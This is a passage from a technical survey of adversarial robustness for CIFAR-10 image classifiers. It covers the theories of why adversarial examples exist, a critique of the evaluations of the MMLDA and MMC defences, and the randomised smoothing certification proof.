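Other theorems don't assume a flat boundary and apply to any classifier. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many dimensions, if a region holds a reasonable share of a sphere or a Gaussian cloud, nearly every other point in the sphere or cloud is close to that region. If the classifier's errors form such a region, nearly every input is close to an error.

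In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial task, telling apart two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the typical distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and d is the number of dimensions. Keeping errors far away therefore requires a very low error rate. An error rate of 1% limits the typical distance to about 0.10, and even one error in a million limits it to about 0.21, less than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres.

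Shafahi and colleagues asked in the same year whether adversarial examples are inevitable for more general data. Their theorems assume that inputs lie on a sphere or in a cube (images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube). They also assume an upper limit on the density of each class, which means that a class cannot be concentrated in a very small part of the space. The guarantee that adversarial examples exist weakens as this limit rises, and it disappears if a class occupies only a minute fraction of the cube.

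Natural images are probably concentrated in a small part of the input space. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 effective dimensions out of 3,072. People also label slightly altered images without difficulty, so not every classifier has to be vulnerable to small perturbations. The theorems show that high dimension can make robustness very hard to achieve, but their assumptions do not describe CIFAR-10 well enough to prove that robustness at 8/255 is out of reach.

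### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial perturbations exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function that maps an image to a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label on ordinary images, and robust if that correlation holds under the worst permitted perturbation. Many features may be useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it encourages networks to use these features, even if people cannot see them.

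Their best-known experiment trained a network on images with apparently wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target label for each training image. In one version the target is random. In another it is always the class after the correct one, so that every dog gets the target "frog".
3. Perturb each image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigns it to the target.
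4. Discard the correct label and store the perturbed image under its target label. To a person, the new training set contains pictures of dogs labelled as frogs.
5. Train a new network from scratch on this set alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network scored 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with shifted targets, against 10% for guessing and about 95% for a network trained on the original data. The second figure is more informative, because a network that had learned from the visible content of the shifted set would label every dog a frog and score close to zero. The new network can only have learned to recognise frogs from the perturbations, which must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of frogs.

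The journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. Goh examined whether the perturbations had also introduced robust features of the target class. He found some leakage with random targets but not with shifted ones, so the shifted version is the cleaner evidence. Wallace showed that a network can learn to classify from another network's mistakes even when the images are unperturbed, which makes the experiment a special case of copying one network's knowledge into another through its errors.

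In the reply that bears most directly on the general claim, Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that fooled a network, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learned almost nothing about the target class. Some perturbations therefore only exploit flaws in a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but said they had claimed only that fragile features exist and that standard attacks use them. It remains uncertain how much of the collapse in accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from fragile features and how much from flaws in individual networks.

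Fragile features also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same data will find the same useful patterns. Salvatore and colleagues object that the theory treats a way of seeing that differs from human vision as acceptable. Their stronger objection is empirical, as they find that robust networks change the whole set of inputs assigned to a class. Salvatore and colleagues would not expect this if the networks had merely stopped using certain patterns.

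### Too little data

Training a robust classifier may also take more examples than training an accurate one. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that it does when each class follows a Gaussian distribution. In this setting, according to Salvatore and colleagues' summary, the number of examples needed for robust classification grows at least in proportion to √d.

A numerical illustration shows what the extra examples are used for. Each class average is a list of 3,072 values, each +1 or −1, and one class's list is the negative of the other's. Every example is its class average plus noise of standard deviation 3.72. A simple learner flips the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as its weights.

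| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an L∞ attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 2% |
| 55 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. On new inputs that noise averages out over 3,072 values, so it doesn't reduce clean accuracy. But an attacker can exploit every weight, including the ones that are pure noise, which makes the worst-case shift about three times what it would be with perfect weights. With 55 examples, roughly √3,072, the noise is small enough that the attacker can exploit little beyond the real difference between the classes.

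CIFAR-10 images don't follow the Gaussian distributions assumed in the calculation, so it can't be used to estimate how many images would be enough. It does imply that more data should keep improving robust accuracy long after clean accuracy has levelled off. Salvatore and colleagues note that adding synthetic images to the training set has been a successful defence, and the benchmark results below show the size of the gain.

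### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Defended networks usually lose some accuracy on clean images. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images lost about eight percentage points. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a loss may be unavoidable, even with unlimited data.

The theoretical argument uses an invented distribution with labels +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its negative otherwise. Many weak features are each drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label. With 3,072 weak features and η = 3/√3,072 ≈ 0.054, each one alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but their average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η ≈ 0.108 can reverse the sign of every weak feature's mean, so that the average has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time. A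 classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under the same attack, because 0.108 is too small to turn +1 into −1.

No other classifier can combine the two advantages either. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ on this distribution has robust accuracy of at most 19δ at that budget, so a clean accuracy of 99.5% limits robust accuracy to 9.5%. The weak features are useful but fragile, and the attack succeeds because thousands of small changes add up.

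The proof depends on the classes overlapping once the attacker has perturbed the images. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2020 on real image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differ by 0.21 in the L∞ norm, or about 54/255, which is nearly seven times the usual budget. The closest test and training images from different classes were about as far apart.

With this separation, a classifier can be both accurate and robust on those images if it gives every point within 0.1 of an image the same label as that image. Regions with different labels cannot overlap, because their centres are at least 0.21 apart, and every image keeps its label under any change of up to 8/255. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and their poor generalisation, and is not an unavoidable result of the data.

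This is strong evidence against the claim that CIFAR-10 itself forces a trade-off, but it has two limits. The construction uses the correct label of each image, so it gives no way to label a new one. The measured gap also applies only to a finite set of images, and a much larger set might contain closer pairs. Schmidt's result helps reconcile the two sides, since a robust and accurate classifier may exist even if 50,000 images are too few to learn it.

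Evidence from MNIST also counts against a general conflict between robustness and accuracy. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, its error on clean test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Whether robustness reduces accuracy on clean images evidently depends on the task, the perturbation budget and the amount of data.

### Features that share directions

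Since 2025, several researchers have looked for an explanation inside the network. Their starting point is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by assigning them directions that are not quite perpendicular. If aⱼ is the strength of feature j and vⱼ its direction, of length 1, the network reads off

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i.

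Interference is the total amount that overlapping features add to a feature's reading. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. If fifty features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to pixels.

Stevinson and colleagues used a synthetic task to test whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack. They could calculate the best attack from the feature directions, and the perturbations that PGD found were almost parallel to it, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and all 1,000 attacks failed. Superposition also explained how often attacks transferred between networks. Networks trained on uncorrelated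 inputs arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strongly correlated inputs led to nearly the same arrangement in every network, and 98% of attacks transferred.

They then trained vision transformers, rather than the residual networks above, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the final layer. For each successful attack at 2/255, they compared its effect on the classes not directly involved with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions.

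| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean accuracy | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

Overlap in the final layer explains the pattern of the attacks very well when the network must fit ten classes into two dimensions, but poorly when it has room for all ten. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of dimensions in that layer. Stevinson and colleagues found that a strong penalty on large weights can bring the overlap back without a bottleneck, by reducing the number of dimensions the network actually uses from 29 to 6. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Their measurements on real images concern the pattern of an attack, and a gain in robust accuracy from removing the overlap would be stronger evidence.

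Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. In toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, they varied the amount of superposition and found that vulnerability changed with it, except for a dip when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition. They also suggest that the perturbations in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment taught a new network something because they consist of interfering combinations of useful features.

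Gorton and Lewis's evidence from realistic networks is indirect, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network. They compared existing networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by fitting sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rebuild a network's internal activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. That activity might also be easier to rebuild for some other reason, although Gorton and Lewis could not think of one.

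### The inputs a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all inputs that a network labels with confidence, whether or not they resemble pictures. For the class "cat", this set contains every input of 3,072 numbers to which the network assigns a probability above 0.9 of being a cat. To sample it, they started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that their CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned a class to 93.4% of images of pure Gaussian noise, and that about half of these errors were "frog".

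The main measure is the participation ratio, which counts how many directions the samples really vary in:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance along one principal direction, and D is 3,072. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. The ratio is about 10 for photographs of a CIFAR-10 class and about 3,060 for the sets of inputs that RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10 assigns to a class.

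On this account, a set that spreads in nearly every direction should pass close to nearly every image, including images of other classes. In a simplified model where the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, each of the D − d directions in which it does not extend adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point. The squared distance is about 500 for a set with few dimensions and about 50 for one that spans the space.

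Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower dimension and greater distance. Even the most robust networks had ratios of about 250, far above those of the photographs. Samples from most of the sets look like noise. But in a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, people can recognise samples from the classes with the lowest ratios (80 for deer, 133 for dog and 140 for horse).

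The pattern is striking but does not yet establish a cause, because the networks differed in many ways and none had been trained specifically to reduce dimension. The two confirmed predictions are also not very independent. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify random noise as a cat, the samples will be almost identical to the starting noise and will vary in nearly all 3,072 directions for that reason alone. High dimension also does not guarantee closeness, since a very small ball varies equally in every direction and is still far from most points. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43.21% with ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can gain considerable robustness before its dimension is close to that of photographs.

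### Predictions that separate the explanations

Most of these accounts can be true together. Nearly all of them involve many small effects adding up, whether those effects come from fragile features, weights made noisy by too little data, or overlapping directions inside the network. Stevinson and colleagues add that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the image, so removing one cause may expose the next.

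The explanations disagree most clearly about whether better training can help. If high dimension alone made adversarial examples inevitable at 8/255, no method could raise robust accuracy much. The network with 71.07% robust accuracy and the separation that Yang and colleagues measured are both evidence against that. If the cause is a shortage of data, the same architecture should become more robust when it trains on more images. If accuracy and robustness truly conflict, clean accuracy should keep falling as robust accuracy rises, however much data there is.

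If adversarial noise works because some features are fragile, a robust network has to stop using them and will lose whatever accuracy they provided. Under the superposition explanation, the fault lies in how the network stores features, and Stevinson and colleagues expect the same feature to become harmless once its direction no longer overlaps with the directions that decide the class. Distinguishing the two explanations on CIFAR-10 would require a way to reduce overlap in a full-sized network without changing its features, which researchers do not yet have.

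The dimension hypothesis is easier to test. Someone could train a network without adversarial images to shrink the set of inputs it assigns to each class, then attack it with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy should rise if dimension is the cause. If it stayed near zero, low dimension would look more like a by-product of adversarial training.

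## MMLDA: the theory, the training method and its authors' tests

Ordinary training may leave decision boundaries too close to the images. One remedy is to fix the boundaries in advance, far from every class, and train the network to fit them. Pang and colleagues tried this in 2018 with MMLDA, which fixes the class centres in feature space before training. In their CIFAR-10 tests, MMLDA kept about 90% accuracy under attacks that left an ordinary network with about 5%. However, some of their results contradict others, and the same group later reported far lower accuracy for MMLDA.

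### Where to put the class centres

The theory starts from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a statistical classifier that assumes the features z of class i follow a Gaussian distribution around a centre μᵢ, with the same spread for every class. Pang and colleagues rescale the features so that each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the classes are equally common, LDA then assigns z to the nearest centre, and the boundary between two classes lies halfway between their centres.

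Let Δ be the distance between two centres. The average distance from a feature of one class to the boundary with the other is

E[d] = √(2/π) · e^(−Δ²/8) + (Δ/2)(1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2)),

where Φ is again the standard Gaussian probability. Once Δ exceeds 10, this is practically equal to Δ/2. Pang and colleagues define the robustness of the classifier as the smallest such average over all pairs of classes, which is about half the distance between the two closest centres.

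Centres could move apart forever, so the problem needs a limit on their size. Suppose that the L centres add up to zero and that none is longer than √C. The best possible arrangement follows in three steps:

1. The squared distances between centres, summed over all ordered pairs, come to 2L(‖μ₁‖² + … + ‖μ_L‖²), which is at most 2L²C.
2. There are L(L − 1) ordered pairs, so the average squared distance is at most 2LC/(L − 1).
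3. The closest pair cannot be further apart than the average, so half its distance is at most ½√(2LC/(L − 1)) = √(LC/(2(L − 1))).

A set of centres reaches this bound only if every centre has length √C and all the distances are equal, which means that

μᵢ · μⱼ = C/(1 − L) for every pair of different classes.

Three such centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. CIFAR-10 has L = 10, and Pang and colleagues set C = 100. Each centre then has length 10, any two have an inner product of −100/9 ≈ −11.1, and the distance between them is √(100 + 100 + 22.2) ≈ 14.9. The bound is half that distance, 7.45.

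A short algorithm constructs the centres one at a time. The first is (10, 0, 0, …) and the second is (−1.11, 9.94, 0, …). The second centre's first coordinate gives the required inner product with the first centre, and its second coordinate brings the length up to 10. The algorithm builds each later centre in the same way, and any rotation of the whole set is equally good.

The optimal arrangement is only slightly better than the much simpler choice of ten perpendicular vectors of length 10, which are 14.1 apart and give 7.07 instead of 7.45. Most of any benefit would therefore have to come from fixing well-separated centres rather than from optimising their positions.

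### Training and classification

Bayes' theorem turns the Gaussian assumption into a probability for each class:

P(y = k | z) = πₖ e^(−‖z − μₖ‖²/2) / Σᵢ πᵢ e^(−‖z − μᵢ‖²/2)

Here πₖ is the share of images that belong to class k, which is 1/10 for every class in CIFAR-10. Because the centres are equally long, the squared lengths cancel and the formula simplifies to

P(y = k | z) = e^(z·μₖ) / Σᵢ e^(z·μᵢ).

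This is an ordinary softmax layer whose weights W are the fixed centres and whose constants b are zero. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss but adjusts only the feature extractor, so it takes little more computation than training an undefended network. Pang and colleagues chose C = 100 because it gave the lowest error on held-out clean images. Smaller values make the classes overlap, and larger ones encourage overfitting.

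MMLDA returns the most probable class for every input and has no rule for abstaining, so its coverage is 100%. The class probability would also be an unsafe basis for rejecting unusual inputs. For example, a feature at 5μ₁ is 40 units from the nearest centre, much further than the centres are from one another, but the formula gives class 1 a probability of almost 1.

### From features to pixels

The theorem's guarantee covers changes to features, not the pixel changes an attacker makes. If the feature extractor stretches any change to an image by at most a factor of K, moving a feature by 7.45 takes a pixel change with an L2 length of at least 7.45/K. K would have to be below 14.9 to guarantee that no L2 change of 0.5 moves a feature from its centre to a boundary. A change within the L∞ budget of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, so the same guarantee for that budget would require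 K to be below 4.3.

Neither the theorem nor the training loss limits K. Pang and colleagues expect robustness in feature space to produce robustness in pixel space, but they do not prove that it does. A larger bound does not by itself make the classifier more robust to pixel changes. For example, making every feature and every centre ten times longer raises the bound from 7.45 to 74.5, but each image is still nearest to the same centre, so the same pixel changes still cause errors.

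The assumption of unit spread is supposed to rule out this kind of rescaling, but a trained network need not satisfy it. If the test features followed the assumed distribution, a feature would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being nearer to a wrong centre. The MMLDA network misclassified 8.04% of clean test images, so the features of at least those images were far from where the theory predicts.

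### The 2018 results

Pang and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-32, a small residual network, one with MMLDA and one with an ordinary softmax layer. The softmax version had a slightly lower error on clean images, 7.13%. The researchers attacked both versions with FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), the iterative least-likely class method (ILCM) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). ILCM takes the same small steps as BIM but pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. JSMA changes a few influential pixel values by a large amount.

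The tests use pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5, a range of 1, so multiplying ε by 255 converts it to levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The smallest ε tested, 0.04, is about 10 levels, slightly more than the conventional 8. The largest, 0.20, is 51 levels, a fifth of the full range.

| Perturbation | Network | FGSM | BIM | ILCM | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (10 levels) | Softmax | 20.0% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 65.6% |
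| | MMLDA | 91.3% | 91.2% | 70.0% | 91.2% |
| 0.12 (31 levels) | Softmax | 10.2% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 20.5% |
| | MMLDA | 90.7% | 90.1% | 42.5% | 91.1% |
| 0.20 (51 levels) | Softmax | 10.7% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| | MMLDA | 89.5% | 89.7% | 31.2% | 91.8% |

Taken at face value, the BIM column shows an almost perfect defence. MMLDA labelled 91.96% of clean images correctly, and BIM lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point at 10 levels and by about two points at 51. Pang and colleagues note that people can usually see noise above 0.05, or about 13 levels.

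They also reported that MMLDA beat adversarial training, whose best accuracy against BIM on CIFAR-10 was 9.4%. But they used a weak form of adversarial training, in which they generated adversarial images against an already trained network and then fine-tuned it on a mixture of these and clean images. Mądry and colleagues, who generated new images against the current network throughout training, had already reached 50.0% under seven-step PGD at 8 levels.

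### Contradictions between the attacks

The ILCM results alone show that BIM missed most of the errors it could have caused. Both attacks had the same budget, and an image that ILCM pushes into any wrong class is also a success for an attacker who only wants an error. At 51 levels, MMLDA classified 89.7% of images correctly after BIM but only 31.2% after ILCM, so ILCM caused an error where BIM did not on at least 58.5% of the test images. The table supports an upper bound on robust accuracy of 31.2% at 51 levels and 70.0% at 10 levels, not 89.7% and 91.2%.

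The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack casts further doubt on the high figures. It looks for the smallest change that causes an error, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′),

where f measures how far the score of the correct class is above the best wrong score. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and the attack searches for a suitable value. With nine search steps and up to 10,000 iterations for each, C&W fooled both networks on nearly 100% of images. The average distortion was 0.67 for the softmax network and 2.80 for MMLDA, on the scale from 0 to 255.

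Pang and colleagues took their measure of distortion from a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who used the root-mean-square change per pixel value. C&W's average distortion of 2.80 therefore means that it typically changed values by about 3 levels. BIM could change every value by up to 51 levels and still failed on about 90% of images. By far the simplest explanation is that BIM was poor at finding changes that would fool the classifier.

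The average distortion does not prove this by itself, because C&W may concentrate its change in a few values. If an attack changes one value by 51 levels and leaves the other 3,071 unchanged, the distortion is 51/√3,072 ≈ 0.92. In principle, every C&W image could have a distortion of 2.80 and still exceed BIM's limit of 51 levels in at least one value. The average also doesn't show how much the distortion varies from image to image. Counting the C&W images in which no value changed by more than 51 levels would have settled the question, since each one that the network misclassified would be a valid adversarial image at BIM's largest budget.

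The formula for the loss suggests why BIM failed. At the centre of its class, a feature has a score of 100 for the correct class and −11.1 for each of the others. The softmax then gives each wrong class a probability of e^(−111), or about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹, which the 32-bit arithmetic normally used for networks rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

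(p_y − 1) ∇h_y + Σ pᵢ ∇hᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i,

where h stands for the scores and p for the probabilities. If p_y rounds to 1 and every other probability rounds to 0, the whole gradient is zero and BIM has no direction to follow.

ILCM uses the same loss with a wrong class t in place of the correct one. Since p_t is close to 0 and p_y is close to 1, its gradient is about ∇h_y − ∇h_t, which does not vanish. C&W also avoids the vanishing gradient, because it works on the scores before the softmax. The two attacks that did well against MMLDA are therefore the two that still work when the softmax is saturated. The results are also consistent with a second weakness of BIM, whose steps add up to only ε. Pang and colleagues do not state how many steps they used.

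Another sign of a failing attack is that BIM did no better than FGSM at the largest budget. Accuracy was 89.5% after a single step and 89.7% after repeated steps, whereas on the softmax network, repeating the step more than halved accuracy.

The clearest correction comes from a second paper by the same group, *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019). The group retrained MMLDA on ResNet-32 as a baseline for a new method and attacked it with PGD at 8/255, a smaller budget than any in the 2018 table, using steps of 2/255. Accuracy was 16.5% after 10 steps, 9.7% after 50, and at most 1% when the attack targeted a particular wrong class. An ordinary softmax network scored 3.7%, 3.6% and at most 1% under the same attacks. The paper does not discuss the gap between these results and the earlier 91.2%. An outside test, described below, measured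 45.71%.

The advantage under C&W also shrank, though MMLDA still seems to make the attack a little harder. In 2018, fooling MMLDA took 4.2 times as much distortion as fooling the softmax network. In the later tests, the average L2 changes were 0.10 for MMLDA and 0.07 for softmax, a ratio of about 1.4. The 2018 average of 2.80 corresponds to an L2 length of about 0.61 on the scale from 0 to 1. If a typical feature sits at its centre and has to move 7.45 to reach a boundary, an image change of 0.10 implies that the network magnifies the attacker's change about 75 times.

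### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

The new method in the 2019 paper was the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss. It keeps the fixed centres of MMLDA, again with length 10, but drops the softmax from training:

L = ½‖z − μ_y‖²

The MMC loss corrects a fault in MMLDA. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores, so it does not pull features towards their centres. If a feature moves outwards from μ_y to 2μ_y, the gap between the correct score and the others doubles from 111 to 222, and the MMLDA loss falls slightly further. The same move raises the MMC loss from 0 to 50.

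An older method, the center loss of Wen and colleagues (2016), also penalises this distance but learns the centres during training. It needs an additional softmax loss, because otherwise the network can reach zero loss by setting all the features and centres to zero, which is impossible when the centres are fixed.

Pang and colleagues also had a broader motive. Since Schmidt's theorem implies a need for more data, they hoped to use the existing examples better by packing their features closely together. They calculate that the density of training features with loss value c is proportional to

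Nₖ pₖ(c) / c^((d−1)/2),

where Nₖ is the number of training images in class k, pₖ(c) is the relative frequency of that loss value, and d is the number of feature dimensions. Features with a small loss all lie within a small sphere, so their density can become very high. For softmax losses, the corresponding density depends on the number of images that share both a class and a closest rival class. On CIFAR-10 that is about 50,000/10² = 500 images on average, against 5,000 for a whole class.

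The argument is weakest in its step from density to robustness. Schmidt's theorem concerns additional examples, and packing the features of the same 50,000 images more tightly does not add any. The loss specifies where the features of those images should lie, but not where the features of a slightly altered, unseen image should lie. As with MMLDA, it does not prevent a small pixel change from causing a large feature change.

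Pang and colleagues adapted the attacks to the new loss for their tests. The untargeted attack pushed a feature away from the centre of its own class, and the targeted attack pulled it towards the centre of a chosen wrong class. *Max Mahalanobis Training*, the code page for both papers, explains that the attack library uses softmax cross-entropy by default and that users must edit it by hand to run these versions. The results below are for ResNet-32 at 8/255, and the column headings give the number of PGD steps.

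| Training | Clean accuracy | Targeted, 10 | Targeted, 50 | Untargeted, 10 | Untargeted, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.9% | ≤ 1% | ≤ 1% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| MMLDA | 92.4% | ≤ 1% | ≤ 1% | 16.5% | 9.7% |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3% | 43.5% | 20.9% | 29.2% | 18.4% |
| MMC | 92.7% | 48.7% | 26.6% | 36.0% | 24.8% |
| Adversarial (targeted), softmax | 83.7% | 70.6% | 69.8% | 49.7% | 47.8% |
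| Adversarial (targeted), MMC | 83.0% | 69.2% | 67.0% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| Adversarial (untargeted), softmax | 80.9% | 69.8% | 69.4% | 55.4% | 53.9% |
| Adversarial (untargeted), MMC | 81.8% | 70.8% | 70.1% | 56.3% | 55.0% |

Without adversarial training, the MMC loss raised accuracy under the 50-step untargeted attack from 3.6% to 24.8% and barely lowered clean accuracy. With random centres of the same length, accuracy under attack was 18.4%, so most of the reported gain came from the new loss and a smaller part from the optimal arrangement of the centres. With the deeper ResNet-110, accuracy under this attack rose to 31.4%, which Pang and colleagues took as a sign that the loss makes better use of a large network.

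The untargeted attack, however, had its own weakness because it could move a feature away from its centre without bringing it closer to any other. This happens on the way from μ_y to 2μ_y, where the label doesn't change. Pang and colleagues had a better objective, which also pulls the feature towards the nearest wrong centre, but they used it only for C&W. At 16/255, accuracy was 17.5% under the 50-step untargeted attack and 13.4% under the targeted one, although causing any error should be easier than causing a particular one.

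They also tested the network with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them. As they let SPSA use more samples per estimate, accuracy under the untargeted version fell from 57.0% to 37.0%, close to the 36.0% under ten-step PGD. They concluded that the robustness did not come from gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients although adversarial perturbations exist. But SPSA and PGD pursued the same objective, so their agreement shows that the computed gradients of that objective were accurate but doesn't show that following them was a good way to cause errors.

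The C&W attack again found much smaller changes than the PGD results would suggest, with an average L2 length of 0.17, about a third of the conventional L2 budget. An attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), described below, confirmed the doubts by cutting accuracy to below 0.5% at almost the same L∞ budget.

One test used random noise, so its results did not depend on the quality of an attack. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to each pixel value, the MMC network labelled 69.3% of images correctly, compared with 57.9% for MMLDA and 52.0% for softmax. Compact features therefore seem to help against random noise, but the adversarially trained networks did better, at 79% to 84%.

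The MMC loss could plausibly make adversarial training more effective, because it pulls the features of a clean image and its perturbed copy towards the same point. This limits the distance between them, so the network learns directly not to amplify the perturbation. In tests by Pang and colleagues, the MMC loss raised accuracy under the 50-step untargeted attack by 5.7 percentage points when a targeted attack generated the training images, but by only 1.1 points when an untargeted attack did. In both cases most of the robustness came from adversarial training, which lowered clean accuracy to between 81% and 84%.

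## Randomised smoothing: the proof, the voting procedure and certified accuracy

MMLDA's theorem concerns features, so it guarantees nothing about the pixel changes an attacker makes. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about the pixels themselves, and it works with any network. Call the network the base classifier f, and let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

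g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest

Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for such a classifier, using inequalities from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much one record can affect a published result. Li and colleagues proved a stronger one in 2018. Both guarantees underestimated how robust g is. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the exact radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

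### The theorem

Suppose that f gives the most common class to noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same label for every change to the image with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian probability Φ. This R is the certified radius. If the votes split between two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. No change shorter than 0.64 can alter the label, which covers the conventional L2 budget of 0.5.

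The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the network can be any size and needs no limit on how steeply its scores change, a limit that the argument for MMLDA lacked. But the guarantee covers only g, and the base classifier f may be as fragile as any undefended network. The theorem also shows only that g's label is stable, so the label can still be wrong.

### The proof for two classes

Noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud around it, and f gives class A to a share p_A of them. When the attacker replaces x with x + δ, the cloud keeps its shape but is centred on x + δ. g's label stays the same if f still gives class A to more than half of the new cloud.

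Nobody knows which points f labels A, so the proof looks for the worst possibility:

1. At any point z, divide the density of the new cloud by the density of the old one. The ratio is a constant times exp(δ·(z − x)/σ²), so it rises steadily in the direction of the attack.
2. The worst f must label a share p_A of the old cloud as A, but as little as possible of the new cloud. It should therefore choose the points where the ratio is lowest. Replacing any of them with points of equal weight in the old cloud but a higher ratio would only add to A's share of the new one. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests.
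3. The points with the lowest ratio all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The worst base classifier is therefore linear.
4. For that classifier, only the noise along δ matters, and it is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x to leave a share p_A of the old cloud on the near side.
5. The attack moves the centre of the cloud a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary, so A's share of the new cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

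In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, an attack of length 0.5 leaves class A with at least Φ(1.28 − 1) = 61% of the votes.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a shorter proof that handles any number of classes. They showed that moving the image by ‖δ‖ changes Φ⁻¹ of any class's vote share by at most ‖δ‖/σ. In the worst case, this value falls for the leading class and rises for the runner-up, both at the maximum rate. The two values meet when each has covered half the gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B), which gives the formula for R.

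Ford and colleagues used the two-class formula to predict the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. Their prediction assumed a flat boundary and was only approximate for real networks. For a smoothed classifier, the formula guarantees a minimum distance, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

### Why the bound is tight

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same two probabilities but its smoothed version gives a different label after the change. The linear classifier in the proof is an example.

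The four-pixel classifier from the background section illustrates this. Its weights have length √18 = 4.24 and its score is 0.2, so the image is 0.2/4.24 = 0.047 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, about 53.8% of noisy copies are classified correctly, and the certified radius, 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.538), is also 0.047. Smoothing certifies the whole distance but does not increase it, because smoothing a two-class linear classifier changes none of its labels.

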